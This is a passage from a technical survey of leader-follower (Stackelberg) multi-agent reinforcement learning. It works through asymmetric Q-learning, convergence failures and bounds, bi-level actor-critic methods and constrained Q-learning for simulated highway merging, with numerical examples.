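The leader's value for the pair actually played converges to 2.5, the discounted sum of a reward of 0.5 per step forever at a discount of 0.8. The leader's entries start 2.0 below their limits, and each update removes a fifth of the remaining error, so they are 1.6 below after the first update.

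### Könönen's three steps

Könönen describes the choice of actions in a more roundabout way.

1. Find the pair of actions with the highest leader value in the current state, whatever the follower wants. This is the cooperative pair.
2. For each leader action, predict the follower's reply and look up the leader's value for the resulting pair. Pick the action for which this value is closest to the cooperative value.
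3. Let the follower give its best reply to that action.

With the starting values above, the cooperative pair is (2, 2), worth 0.9 to the leader. Action 1 would give the leader 0.2, a distance of 0.7 from 0.9, and action 2 would give it 0.5, a distance of 0.4, so the leader picks action 2.

No entry in the leader's table for that state exceeds the cooperative value, so the distance is always the cooperative value minus what the leader would get, and minimizing it maximizes the leader's payoff. The cooperative pair therefore does not affect the outcome, and a program can skip step 1 and compute $\ell(s)$ directly. The same holds during learning, when Könönen replaces the strict minimum with a soft one so that the leader sometimes tries other actions. A soft minimum over distances gives each action the same probability as a soft maximum over values, because each distance is a constant minus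 the corresponding value and the constant cancels.

### What each player has to know

The leader needs both tables, since it cannot predict the follower's reply without $Q_2$. To update $Q_2$, it must also see the follower's rewards. The follower can act with $Q_2$ alone, because it sees the leader's action before replying. To learn, however, it needs both tables, because the update for $Q_2$ contains $\ell(s')$, the leader's action in the next state, which is computed from both.

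The follower could avoid this by waiting one step and using the action the leader actually takes, although some of those actions will be exploratory. Rokhlin (2019), in *Q-learning in a stochastic Stackelberg game*, studies a cruder follower, which assumes that the leader will repeat its current action in the next state. The leader does not see the follower's actions or rewards, so it can only learn an average return for each of its own actions. Both players randomise, favouring actions with higher Q-values. Rokhlin proves that learning converges if some pair of deterministic stationary strategies makes every state reachable from every other.

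A leader this poorly informed can still do reasonably well under action commitment, because the reward it receives for each action already reflects the follower's reply. In the two-by-two game, once the follower has learned to reply, the leader would find that action 1 yields roughly 0.2 and action 2 roughly 0.5, so it would prefer action 2, as would a leader with both tables. However, it cannot predict a reply that it has not yet experienced.

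### The comparison with Nash Q-learning

The main alternative at the time was Nash Q-learning, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman developed for players who move simultaneously. Its update has the same form, but the value of the next state is the player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the one-move game defined by the current Q-tables.

That value can be ambiguous. In one of Könönen's examples, both players choose between two options. If both choose the first, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose the second, the payoffs are reversed, and if they differ, both get 0. This game has three Nash equilibria, worth 3, 1 and 0.75 to player 1, and Nash Q-learning needs a rule for choosing among them. If player 1 leads, it chooses the first option, player 2 does the same, and the value to player 1 is 3. Fixing the order of play removes the ambiguity as long as the follower is never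 indifferent between its options.

Having the leader choose first also reduces computation. Finding the Stackelberg solution takes one pass through the table, whereas nobody knows a fast general method for finding Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium may also exist only in mixed strategies, so Nash Q-learning has to handle probability distributions over actions, while asymmetric Q-learning works with single actions.

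With more than two agents, Könönen combines the two approaches. Suppose agent 1 moves first and agents 2 and 3 then move simultaneously. For each action of agent 1, the method finds a Nash equilibrium between agents 2 and 3, and agent 1 picks the action whose equilibrium gives it the highest payoff. If every agent has two actions, each agent needs a table of 8 entries. Writing the same game as a single simultaneous one would take 32 entries per agent, because each follower would choose among four plans, each specifying a response to both of the leader's possible actions.

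Könönen tested this on a game with two states and three agents, each with two actions. In one state, agent 1 moves first, then agents 2 and 3 move at the same time. In the other, all three move in turn. The discount factor was 0.99, and the program visited each combination of state and actions 5,000 times. Könönen plots the changes in agent 1's values for one state. These changes became very small after about 700 iterations, and Könönen describes the other cases as similar.

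The learned values are correct. For one action in the first state, agent 1's table holds 598.492 when the other two agents coordinate and 595.492 when they do not, a difference of 3. In the second state, these values are 601.508 and 592.508, a difference of 9. An agent that alternately earns 3 and 9, starting with 3, has a discounted return of $(3 + 0.99 \times 9)/(1 - 0.99^2) = 598.49$, which matches the first entry.

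But the test is easy. Play switches to the other state whatever the agents do, so the discounted value of the next state adds the same amount to every entry. The best replies therefore depend only on immediate rewards and cannot change as the estimates of the future improve. Convergence is difficult in general because the best replies can change as those estimates improve.

### When a single action is worse than no lead

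Asymmetric Q-learning restricts the leader to one action per state, which substantially lowers the leader's payoff in the two-by-two game. If the players move simultaneously instead, no pair of single actions is stable. From (2, 1), the leader would switch to action 1, the follower would then switch to 2, the leader would return to 2, and the follower would return to 1. The only Nash equilibrium is mixed. The follower plays 1 with probability 0.7, which gives the leader $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.62$ from action 1 and $0.9 - 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.62$ from action 2. The leader plays 1 with probability $7/13$, which makes the follower indifferent between its two actions.

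The leader can also commit to playing action 1 with probability $p$, with the follower seeing $p$ but not the action. The follower expects $0.8 - 0.5p$ from its action 1 and $0.1 + 0.8p$ from its action 2, so it prefers action 1 when $p$ is below $7/13$. The leader then earns $0.5 + 0.3p$, which rises to about 0.66 at $p = 7/13$.

| How the players move | Leader's payoff per step | Follower's payoff per step |
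|---|---|---|
| Leader commits to one action, follower sees it | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Simultaneous moves, Nash equilibrium | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Leader commits to a mixture, follower sees only the probabilities | 0.66 | 0.53 |

In games like rock-paper-scissors, a leader that picks the best single action does worse than it would if both players moved at the same time. The follower's best response depends on the leader's action, so the follower gains from seeing it, and the leader loses more from being observed than it gains from moving first.

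With a discount factor of 0.8, the three leader payoffs are 2.5, 3.1 and 3.31. Asymmetric Q-learning finds 2.5, the correct value for the order of play it assumes. A designer who can decide what the follower observes should hide the leader's action in this game. If the leader also commits to $p = 1/2$, it earns 0.65 and the follower prefers action 1 by 0.05, so the result does not depend on how the follower breaks ties.

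### Why the updates may not converge

In ordinary single-agent Q-learning, we can measure the distance between two tables by their largest difference in any entry. If two tables differ by at most 0.01, their maxima in any state also differ by at most 0.01. After an update with $\gamma = 0.8$, the tables differ by at most 0.008. A map that always shrinks distances by a fixed factor is called a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, such a map has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting table.

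This argument fails with a leader and a follower. Suppose that during learning the leader's table holds the rewards of the two-by-two game. In the follower's table, replies 1 and 2 to the leader's action 1 have values 0.600 and 0.605, and the same replies to action 2 have values 0.8 and 0.1, as before. The follower would answer action 1 with reply 2, which gives the leader 0.2, so the leader picks action 2 and values the state at 0.5.

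If the follower's 0.600 rises to 0.610, the follower would answer the leader's action 1 with its own action 1. That gives the leader 0.8, so the leader picks action 1 and values the state at 0.8. A change of 0.01 in the follower's table has moved the leader's value by 0.3. After discounting, the two sets of tables differ by 0.24, which is 24 times as much as before the update.

The problem comes from using one player's table to choose an entry in the other's. Two replies can have almost the same value for the follower but very different values for the leader. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, because the leader's payoffs are the follower's with the sign reversed. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* proves that the update for these games is a contraction with factor $\gamma$. Nash updates have a similar problem outside zero-sum games. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021)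 explains that Lloyd Shapley's value iteration for zero-sum games has no counterpart in general-sum games, because the value of a general-sum game is not unique.

A method can converge even if its update is not a contraction. The updates converge in the two-by-two game, but in some games they cycle forever. One such game has a discount factor of 0.8 and a single state in which the leader can share or demand.

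- If the leader shares, it gets 0.5, the follower gets 1, and the game ends.
- If the leader demands, the follower can refuse, which ends the game with 0 for the leader and 0.7 for the follower.
- If the follower complies with a demand, the leader gets 1, the follower gets 0, and they play again.

Complying is worthwhile for the follower only if it expects enough from the next round. If it expects the leader to share then, complying is worth $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. That exceeds 0.7, so the follower would comply and the leader prefers to demand. The next update assumes that the leader will demand and the follower will comply in the next round, which lowers the value of complying to $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. Now the follower would refuse, so the leader prefers to share, and the following update returns the value of complying to 0.8. The leader's value for the state alternates between 1.4 and 0.5,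 and no pair of tables stays the same under the update.

A leader that can commit to a lottery for every round does well by sharing with probability $7/12$ each time. Complying is then worth exactly 0.7 to the follower, and if ties are broken in the leader's favour, the leader expects about 1.06. The updates never find this policy because they search only over single actions and repeat the search at every step.

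### A bound that does not shrink to zero

Jeong and Lee derive a limit on how far the leader's table can be from its fixed point $Q_1^*$ after $k$ rounds of value iteration:

$$\|Q_1^k - Q_1^*\|_\infty \le \frac{6}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^k + \frac{3\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the largest error in any entry. The first term on the right shrinks with every round, while the second is constant. The paper describes the result as the first finite-time convergence guarantee for Q-value iteration in general-sum Stackelberg games, though strictly it guarantees only that the error ends up no larger than the constant term.

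The size of that term depends on the slack $\epsilon$, which must satisfy two conditions at every round and at the fixed point. Changing the follower's reply to the leader's chosen action can lower the leader's value by at most $\epsilon$, and changing the leader's action while the follower's stays the same can lower the follower's value by at most $\epsilon$. Each player's action is therefore almost the worst one for the other player. The conditions are adapted from an assumption in earlier work on Nash Q-learning and suit games of near-total conflict.

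In the two-by-two game at its fixed point, the leader picks 2 and the follower picks 1. The leader has 2.5 and would have 2.9 if the follower changed its reply, so its condition needs no slack. The follower has 4.0 and would have only 3.5 if the leader switched to action 1, so $\epsilon$ must be at least 0.5. The constant term is then

$$\frac{3 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.8} = 7.5.$$

The largest Q-value in the game is 4.1, so filling both tables with zeros would give a smaller error than the bound allows. Keeping a factor of $\gamma$ omitted from the proof would lower the constant to 6, which is still too large to be informative. After 20 rounds, the leader's table, initialized with the rewards, is within about 0.02 of its limit, while the bound is about 7.8.

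Jeong and Lee ran the game from five random starts and found that the errors always stayed below the bound. This was guaranteed, because the starting values lie between −1 and 1 and the correct ones between 2.2 and 4.1, so no error can exceed 5.1. The difficulty described above also doesn't arise in this game, because it has only one state. After the first update, every entry in a player's table is that player's reward plus the same constant. The follower's preferences are correct from then on, so the error falls by a fifth each round.

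Using a separate $\epsilon$ for each player would remove part of the looseness. The proof for the leader's table uses only the leader's condition, which holds without slack in this game from the first update onwards. The leader's constant term would therefore vanish here, although the follower's would not.

The bound is even worse for games of common interest. Suppose both players get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The follower's reply is then the best one for the leader, who would lose at least 1 from any other. At a discount of 0.8, the constant term is at least 15, though no Q-value exceeds 5. A single planner choosing both actions would have no trouble with this game. Jeong and Lee also prove that a suitable $\epsilon$ always exists, but the value used in their proof, $2/(1-\gamma)$, gives a constant term of 150 at this discount.

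The bound also requires a fixed point. The sharing game has none, and Jeong and Lee acknowledge that the updates can cycle when suitable conditions don't hold. Even when a fixed point exists, it solves the problem one state at a time, so its value to the leader in the centipede game is 1. Jeong and Lee leave the extension to Q-learning from sampled experience for future work.

### Followers who ignore the future

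Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games*, assume that followers are myopic, which lets them obtain a bound that does shrink. Their example is a market where new firms are unsure whether the established firm will still exist later. In the main version of their method, the rewards are known and the method only has to learn the transition probabilities.

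This removes the source of the instability. The follower's reply to any given leader mixture no longer depends on a table that changes during learning, so a small estimation error cannot change it. With the reply fixed, two leader tables that differ by at most 0.01 give best leader payoffs that also differ by at most 0.01, and the single-agent argument applies again.

Their algorithm plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step, estimating the leader's Q-values by regression on data from earlier episodes. It adds a bonus to combinations of states and actions it has seen little of, so that it will try them. In each state it then solves a one-move Stackelberg game between the leader's estimated Q-values and the followers' known rewards. Since the followers do not see the leader's action, the leader can use mixed strategies. In the two-by-two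 game the algorithm would obtain 0.66, compared with 0.5 for asymmetric Q-learning.

The guarantee concerns regret, which is the leader's total shortfall over all episodes compared with the equilibrium. It grows no faster than

$$H^2\sqrt{d^3 K}$$

up to a constant and logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and its actions. A plain table is the special case with one feature for each entry. Because regret grows with the square root of $K$, the average shortfall per episode halves each time the number of episodes quadruples. No algorithm could improve on this by more than a factor of about $\sqrt{dH}$, again ignoring logarithms.

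A second version learns from a fixed set of recorded games. It subtracts the bonus instead of adding it, which steers the leader away from actions whose value is uncertain. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ if the records cover the situations that arise in equilibrium, even if they cover no others.

Zhong and colleagues allow several followers, who play a Nash equilibrium among themselves. With one follower, each one-move game can be solved by linear programming. With two or more, it is hard to solve in general, and they assume a subroutine that can solve it. When the rewards are unknown, they first estimate them in an exploration phase. Near-ties then matter again, because estimation errors can reverse the ranking of two replies with similar rewards.

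How restrictive it is to assume a myopic follower depends on the application. If only the leader affects the next state, a far-sighted follower behaves exactly like a myopic one, so the guarantee holds for both. For robots on an assembly line, however, *Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Learning for Collaborative Assembly Task Planning* (2024) rejects myopic followers as too conservative, since current robots can predict several steps ahead.

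The same paper points out that asymmetric Q-learning, like ordinary Q-learning, tends to overestimate values because it takes the maximum of several noisy estimates. If two actions are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, the larger estimate is 0.55 on average. The leader's update takes such a maximum at every step and passes the excess on to earlier states.

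### Replies that change gradually

He, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games*, allow far-sighted followers but limit how much each player's best response can change when the other's policy changes. Each player must have a unique best response to every policy of the other. When the leader's policy changes, the follower's best response may change by at most $d_F$ times as much, and $d_L$ is the corresponding limit for the leader's best response. When $d_L d_F < 1$, they prove that exactly one equilibrium exists. Their algorithm alternates between computing the follower's best response to the leader's current policy and computing the leader's best response to the follower's. Each round is a contraction, so the algorithm converges.

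However, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, not a Stackelberg equilibrium in the usual sense. The definition by He and colleagues requires the leader's policy to be best against the follower's equilibrium policy, held fixed, so the two policies are mutual best responses.

In the duopoly with a price of $12 - q_1 - q_2$, each firm's best response falls by half a unit for each unit the other adds, so $d_L d_F = 1/4$ and the condition holds. Alternating best responses move away from the Stackelberg equilibrium even when they start there. Firm 1's output goes from the Stackelberg quantity of 6 to 4.5, then to 4.125, and on towards the Nash quantity of 4.

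The assumptions are also stronger than they look when there are finitely many actions, which is the case He and colleagues treat. A unique best response must then be a single action in each state, because a player willing to randomise would be equally happy with each action in the mixture. A response that changes gradually cannot jump from one action to another, so the two assumptions, taken literally, hold together only if a player's best response never changes. They fail in the two-by-two game, where alternating best responses cycle through the four cells forever.

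He and colleagues therefore smooth the responses. A player picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha Q)$, where $\alpha$ is a smoothing parameter, not a learning rate, and a larger $\alpha$ means a stronger preference for the best action. They bound the error from smoothing by a multiple of a chosen precision $\varepsilon$, still assuming that the exact responses satisfy the conditions above. With two actions per player and $d_L = d_F = 1/2$, the multiple is 11. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the leader's policy is then within 0.11 of the target after four rounds, on a scale where completely different policies are 2 apart.

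Another option is to reward each player for randomising. This changes the game and makes best responses smooth, but convergence still requires enough smoothing. In the two-by-two game, the product of the two rates of change is at most $1.3\alpha^2/16$, so convergence is guaranteed for $\alpha$ up to about 3.5. At 3.5, a follower who sees action 2 and chooses between replies worth 0.8 and 0.1 still picks the worse one about 8% of the time. A follower who made fewer mistakes would be more realistic, but would require a larger $\alpha$, for which the guarantee no longer applies. In either case, the procedure approximates mutual best responses, so the leader does not benefit from commitment.

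He and colleagues extend the method to one leader and a very large population of followers, and apply it to electricity pricing. In their simulation, a utility sets tariffs for a grid with three nodes, each with 3,000 ordinary consumers and between 300 and 1,000 households that own solar panels and batteries. The utility tries to even out the share of income households spend on electricity. Over 100 simulated days, repeated with five random seeds, it learned to charge richer groups higher fixed fees, and wholesale prices became less volatile than without learning. The comparison does not include a utility that anticipates how households respond to a new tariff, so it cannot show how much the leader loses by treating households' behaviour as fixed.

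### Improving the leader's policy at every step

*Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Kudo and Akimoto, 2024) presents an algorithm that aims for steady progress instead of a fixed point. The one-step update does not ensure that the leader's actual return rises. The algorithm therefore evaluates each leader policy against the follower's true long-run best response, and it guarantees that the leader's return never falls from one policy to the next.

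They also need a new target, because there may be no stationary policy that is best from every starting state, as in the centipede game. In one of their examples, the leader earns 1 per step when it persuades the follower to stay in one of two states, which it does by threatening to penalise the follower in the other. It can therefore hold the follower in either state but not in both. With a discount factor of 0.8, holding the follower in state 1 gives the leader a return of 5 if play starts there and 4 if it starts in state 2. Holding it in state 2 reverses these numbers, so neither policy is better from both starting states.

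Kudo and Akimoto therefore aim for the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which the leader cannot do better from one starting state without doing worse from another. They prove that their method reaches it when the leader is myopic, whereas Zhong and colleagues assume a myopic follower. For a far-sighted leader, they prove only that the leader's return never falls. The method also requires known transition probabilities and a follower whose best response the leader can compute, so it is a planning method rather than a way to learn from experience.

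## Bi-level actor-critic: coordinating two agents by ranking them

Könönen's method suits problems in which one agent moves first. *Bi-Level Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to agents that act at the same time and have no natural leader. Such agents can settle on a poor Nash equilibrium when a game has several, as in the test game Escape. Both players receive the payoff in the cell.

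| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| **B** | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Once the players have settled on (A, X), each gets 15. They would each get 30 at (C, Z), but a player who switches to C or Z alone gets 0, so neither switches. Equilibrium selection is the problem of choosing among several equilibria.

Zhang and colleagues rank the players during training. If the row player leads and the follower has learned to answer C with Z, the leader picks C because it yields 30, compared with 15 for A and 10 for B. They say this avoids the selection problem rather than solving it.

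### Three networks

Their method, bi-level actor-critic (Bi-AC), trains three neural networks together:

- the leader's critic $Q_1(s, a_1, a_2)$, which estimates the leader's return from a pair of actions;
- the follower's critic $Q_2(s, a_1, a_2)$, which does the same for the follower;
- the follower's actor $\pi_2(s, a_1)$, which takes the state and the leader's action and outputs a reply.

The leader has no actor. It goes through its actions one at a time, gets the follower's reply to each from $\pi_2$, and looks up the resulting pair in its own critic. After a step that ends in state $s'$, the same search gives the pair of actions to expect next:

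$$a_1' = \arg\max_{a_1} Q_1\big(s', a_1, \pi_2(s', a_1)\big), \qquad a_2' = \pi_2(s', a_1').$$

Training moves each critic's estimate for the actions just taken towards $r_i + \gamma Q_i(s', a_1', a_2')$, much as in Könönen's tables. It also shifts the follower's actor towards replies with high $Q_2$ values given the leader's action.

A second test game, Maintain, shows how the networks interact. The leader picks the row, and its payoff is listed first. A dash means that both players get 0.

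| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 20, 15 | – | – |
| **B** | 30, 0 | 10, 5 | – |
| **C** | – | – | 5, 10 |

Suppose the critics are accurate but the follower's actor starts by responding to every leader action with X. The leader then expects 20 from A, 30 from B and 0 from C, so it plays B. The follower gets 0, and its actor learns to respond to B with Y, which gives it 5. B then gives the leader only 10, so the leader switches to A. The follower still responds to A with X, which is its best response, so play settles at (A, X).

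Only the leader still needs a finite list of actions, because it must score each one to find the best. The follower's actor outputs a reply directly, so the reply can be continuous. The actor also saves computation. If each agent has five actions, the table method looks up 25 follower values to choose the leader's action, while Bi-AC runs the follower's actor five times.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two ways to give the leader continuous actions too, although all their experiments use discrete ones. One is soft Q-learning, which samples actions with higher estimated values more often. The other gives every agent an actor and moves each agent's action in the direction that raises its own critic's estimate. As written, this update holds the follower's action fixed when it computes the leader's direction, so the leader gains nothing from leading. In the duopoly, the leader's output would drift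 from 6 units back to the Nash quantity of 4, as it does when the firms alternate best responses.

### Acting at the same time

After training, both agents get a copy of the leader's critic and the follower's actor, which they use to compute the leader's action from the current state. The leader plays that action while the follower plays the reply to it, and neither has to observe the other or communicate. This works only if both see the same state. When they don't, Zhang and colleagues train an extra actor for each agent that uses only that agent's observations.

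The number of stored copies grows with the number of agents. *Inducing Stackelberg Equilibrium through Spatio-Temporal Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bin Zhang, Lijuan Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with STEP, a method in which one shared network generates the policy network of every agent in the ranking.

Since the follower no longer sees the leader's action, the commitment depends on the leader's program. At (A, X) in Maintain, the leader would get 30 instead of 20 by switching to B while the follower plays X. It doesn't switch because its program evaluates B as if the follower would respond with Y. The follower can therefore rely on the commitment only while nobody retrains or replaces that program, which is easier to ensure for two robots from one developer than for cars from competing companies.

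### Results in the matrix games

Zhang and colleagues compared Bi-AC with five methods that do not rank the agents. I-DQN gives each agent its own Q-learning network and treats the other agent as part of the environment. Hysteretic-DQN and Lenient-DQN modify I-DQN so that an agent gives less weight to bad results, which its partner may have caused. MADDPG gives each agent an actor and a critic that takes both agents' actions as input during training, and TD3 adds a correction for errors in the critics. Zhang and colleagues ran each method 100 times on Escape.

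| Method | Escape: runs reaching (C, Z) | Escape: average payoff | Maintain: average payoffs (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-AC | 90% | 28.5 | 20, 15 |
| MADDPG | 56% | 23.4 | 12, 4.5 |
| I-DQN | 37% | 20.55 | 9.5, 5.5 |
| TD3 | 2% | 15.3 | 11.5, 5 |
| Lenient-DQN | 0% | 13.4 | 8.8, 6.2 |
| Hysteretic-DQN | 0% | 13.25 | 9.1, 5.9 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute Bi-AC's failures in Escape to errors in its neural networks, and they ran a version with tables to confirm this.

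The scores of zero are harder to explain, since Lenient-DQN and Hysteretic-DQN were built for cooperative games like this one. Every method began with 1,000 steps of exploration. Against a partner that picks at random, C yields an average reward of 10, A yields 8.3 and B yields 6.7. Z, X and Y yield the same respective averages for the column player. Even learners that ignore their partners should therefore favour (C, Z) after this phase, and optimistic learners should favour it more strongly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lower bias of Lenient-DQN and Hysteretic-DQN makes an isolated optimum harder to reach. Poor tuning could also explain the scores, and it would make Bi-AC's lead look larger than it is.

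In Maintain, Bi-AC reached (A, X) in every run and the other methods never did. The difference mostly reflects which kind of solution each method is designed to find. (A, X) is not a Nash equilibrium, so a method designed to find one should end at (B, Y) or (C, Z) even if it learns perfectly.

STEP provides separate evidence that ranking helps with equilibrium selection. In a common-interest game where both players can lose up to 100 if they fail to coordinate, STEP found the best outcome in 93 of 100 runs, while MAPPO, which doesn't rank the agents, always converged to a worse equilibrium.

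### Merging onto a highway

In the driving task, a car on a ramp has to merge in front of or behind a car in the main lane. Each car can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The car that passes first gets a reward of 50 and the other gets 10, but both get −10 if they crash. Zhang and colleagues made the main-lane car the leader and trained each method with ten random seeds. The crash rates and average rewards below are calculated from the shares they report.

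| Method | Main-lane car first | Ramp car first | Crash | Average reward, main lane | Average reward, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-AC | 72.2% | 25.2% | 2.6% | 38.4 | 19.6 |
| I-DQN | 58.2% | 41.3% | 0.5% | 33.2 | 26.4 |
| MADDPG | 37.5% | 60.2% | 2.3% | 24.5 | 33.6 |
| TD3 | 38.6% | 55.1% | 6.3% | 24.2 | 30.8 |

Zhang and colleagues count it as a success that the main-lane car goes first more often with their method, and attribute most of the remaining cases to ramp cars that start too fast to give way. They say that the other methods failed to choose which car goes first. But two cars that had not settled the order would collide often, and I-DQN's cars crashed in only 0.5% of cases. So the other methods also settled who goes first, but not always in favour of the same car.

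Compared with I-DQN, Bi-AC raised the leader's average reward by about 5, lowered the follower's by about 7 and produced more crashes. The two cars' rewards add up to 60 whichever car passes first, so only crashes change the total.

### What the convergence proof covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that the learning converges if, in every state and throughout training, some pair of actions gives both players their highest estimated return. Escape has such a pair at (C, Z), but Maintain does not, because the leader's highest payoff is at (B, X) and the follower's is at (A, X). Such a pair is also a Nash equilibrium, so the proof covers only games in which the leader just has to select an equilibrium. Bi-AC can succeed in Maintain without this guarantee because the game lasts one move and the follower chooses among fixed rewards.

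The selection problem can recur in longer games. The preprint of *Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which play either ends or returns to the same state.

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays A** | 0, 0, then repeat | 0, 10, then end |
| **Leader plays B** | 10, 0, then end | −1, −1, then repeat |

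If the leader commits to B in every round, the follower does best by playing A and ending the game, which gives the leader 10. But suppose the critics already predict that the leader will play A in the next round and the follower will collect 10. Without discounting, answering B with B is then worth $-1 + 10 = 9$ to the follower, more than the 0 it would get from answering with A. The leader would get −1 from playing B, so it plays A and gets 0. Once the updates reach either outcome, they leave it unchanged, and the starting estimates determine which one they reach.

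### When both players gain

Zhang and colleagues argue that the Stackelberg equilibrium is often Pareto superior to the Nash equilibria, meaning better for at least one player and worse for neither. When the players have identical payoffs, the Stackelberg equilibrium is never worse than a Nash equilibrium. The follower responds to each row by choosing the highest payoff in it, so the leader picks the row that contains the highest payoff in the whole table. A Nash equilibrium only has to be the highest in its own row and column.

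To study players whose interests don't fully align, they generated random games with ten actions per player, 2,000 for each level of correlation between the players' payoffs. When the correlation was high, both players did better on average at the Stackelberg equilibrium than at the average Nash equilibrium.

In a 10-by-10 game where both agents receive the same payoff, drawn for each cell from a standard normal distribution, the Stackelberg outcome is the best of all 100 cells and is worth about 2.5 on average. A Nash equilibrium only has to be the best of the 19 cells in its row and column, so one picked at random is worth about 1.8 on average. The best Nash equilibrium in such a game is the Stackelberg outcome itself.

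### When the follower loses

A leader that must pick one action rather than randomise does at least as well by going first as in its favourite Nash equilibrium, provided that neither agent randomises in that equilibrium and the follower has only one best reply there. The follower has no such guarantee. In the merging task, each car prefers the equilibrium in which it passes first, and ranking the cars selects the leader's favourite. The follower then gets a reward of 10, whereas choosing between the two equilibria at random would give it 30 on average.

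For continuous actions, *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi, 2010) compares leader-follower play with simultaneous play when each has a unique equilibrium. If both players benefit from a higher action by the other, or both are hurt by it, the follower does better than in simultaneous play when its best response rises with the leader's action, and worse when it falls. If one player benefits and the other is hurt, the rule is reversed.

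The leader changes its action to shift the follower's reply in the leader's favor, which may or may not help the follower. In the duopoly, the leader raises output to make the follower cut back, and the extra output hurts the follower.

Price competition works the other way. Suppose two firms with no costs sell similar products, and each sells $12 - 2p_i + p_j$ units, where $p_i$ is its own price and $p_j$ its rival's. With simultaneous moves, both charge 4 and earn 32. A leader charges about 4.29 because it knows the follower will also raise its price, to about 4.07. The leader then earns 32.1 and the follower 33.2, so both gain, but the follower gains more.

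These examples fit a result in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010). Under similar assumptions, the follower in a symmetric duopoly earns either more than the leader or less than it would if both firms moved at the same time.

When the leader can randomise, the follower may still do better or worse than at the Nash equilibrium. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) cites a family of three-by-three games, due to von Stengel and Zamir, in which either can happen.

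### Choosing who leads

Bi-AC takes the ranking as given, but the choice of leader can affect both players' payoffs. If the column player leads in Maintain, the row player answers X or Y with B, and Z with C. The column player would get 0 from X, 5 from Y and 10 from Z, so it picks Z, which gives the row player 5. Both do worse than when the row player leads, which gives the row player 20 and the column player 15. The row player also does worse than at (B, Y), the Nash equilibrium that pays it 10.

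In *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example of a two-by-two game in which both players get 40 if one leads and 20 if the other does. They argue that changing the order of play usually changes the equilibrium, because an equilibrium shared by both orders would have to satisfy the optimality conditions for each, which gives twice as many equations as unknowns.

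They also trained STEP with different orders on simulated robots, with each robot's joints divided among several agents. On a running robot with three agents, one order scored about 1,200 and the others scored far higher. All the agents in this test share the same reward. A set of actions that maximises that reward satisfies the equilibrium conditions for every order, so reordering the agents does not change the best equilibrium. The order must therefore affect how easily training finds a good solution, even though the agents have no conflict of interest.

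## Constrained Stackelberg Q-learning in simulated driving

In the merging task that Zhang and colleagues used to test Bi-AC, a car loses 10 points for crashing, gets 10 for passing second and gets 50 for passing first. Suppose the car on the ramp can push ahead and will pass first unless it crashes. If the chance of a crash is $p$, pushing ahead earns an average of $50(1-p) - 10p = 50 - 60p$ points. This is more than the 10 points for waiting whenever $p$ is below two thirds, so a car that maximises its average reward will push ahead even with a 60% chance of crashing.

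Zheng and Gu set a limit on crashes that no amount of reward can offset, rather than raising the penalty for crashing. In their constrained leader-follower problem, each agent $i$ maximises its expected discounted reward while keeping its expected discounted cost $G_i$ at or below $d_i$, and the leader anticipates a follower that respects its own limit. The formulation allows several limits per agent, but the experiments use one each. For agents with a small set of actions, Zheng and Gu solve the problem with Constrained Stackelberg Q-learning (CSQ).

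### Four critics and a filter

CSQ trains a reward critic and a cost critic for each agent. There are no actors, so the algorithm has to go through the actions of both players. In each state it does the following:

1. For each leader action, it finds the follower's best reply among those with a predicted cost $G_2$ of at most $d_2$.
2. It discards every leader action that, together with this reply, has a predicted cost $G_1$ above $d_1$.
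3. It picks the remaining leader action with the highest $Q_1$, and the follower gives its reply to that action.

Each car in the driving tests has five actions, which makes 25 action pairs and 100 critic estimates per state. With two agents, computing time grows with the square of the number of actions, since ten actions each make 100 pairs. Zheng and Gu warn that it could grow exponentially with the number of actions, but the exponential growth comes from adding agents. Five agents with five actions each have 3,125 combinations.

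During training the cars usually follow the three steps above but sometimes try a random action. The program stores what happened and trains the critics on batches of stored steps. For a step that ended in state $s'$, it applies the same three steps to $s'$ to find the next pair of actions $(a_1', a_2')$. It then moves the critics' estimates for the actions taken towards

$$r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a_1', a_2') \quad \text{and} \quad c_i + \gamma\, G_i(s', a_1', a_2').$$

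If the step ended the episode, only $r_i$ and $c_i$ remain. The estimates for $s'$ come from slowly updated copies of the critics, a standard way to stabilise training.

The filter has to apply to these training targets as well as to the actions the cars take. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle et al., 2020) shows why with an example in which a single agent chooses between two paths. The first path forks into an unsafe branch worth 3 and a safe branch worth 1. The second path is safe and worth 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the first path at 3, so the agent takes it. If a filter then blocks the unsafe branch, the agent gets only 1. If the filter also applies to the training target, Q-learning values the first path at 1, so the agent takes the second path.

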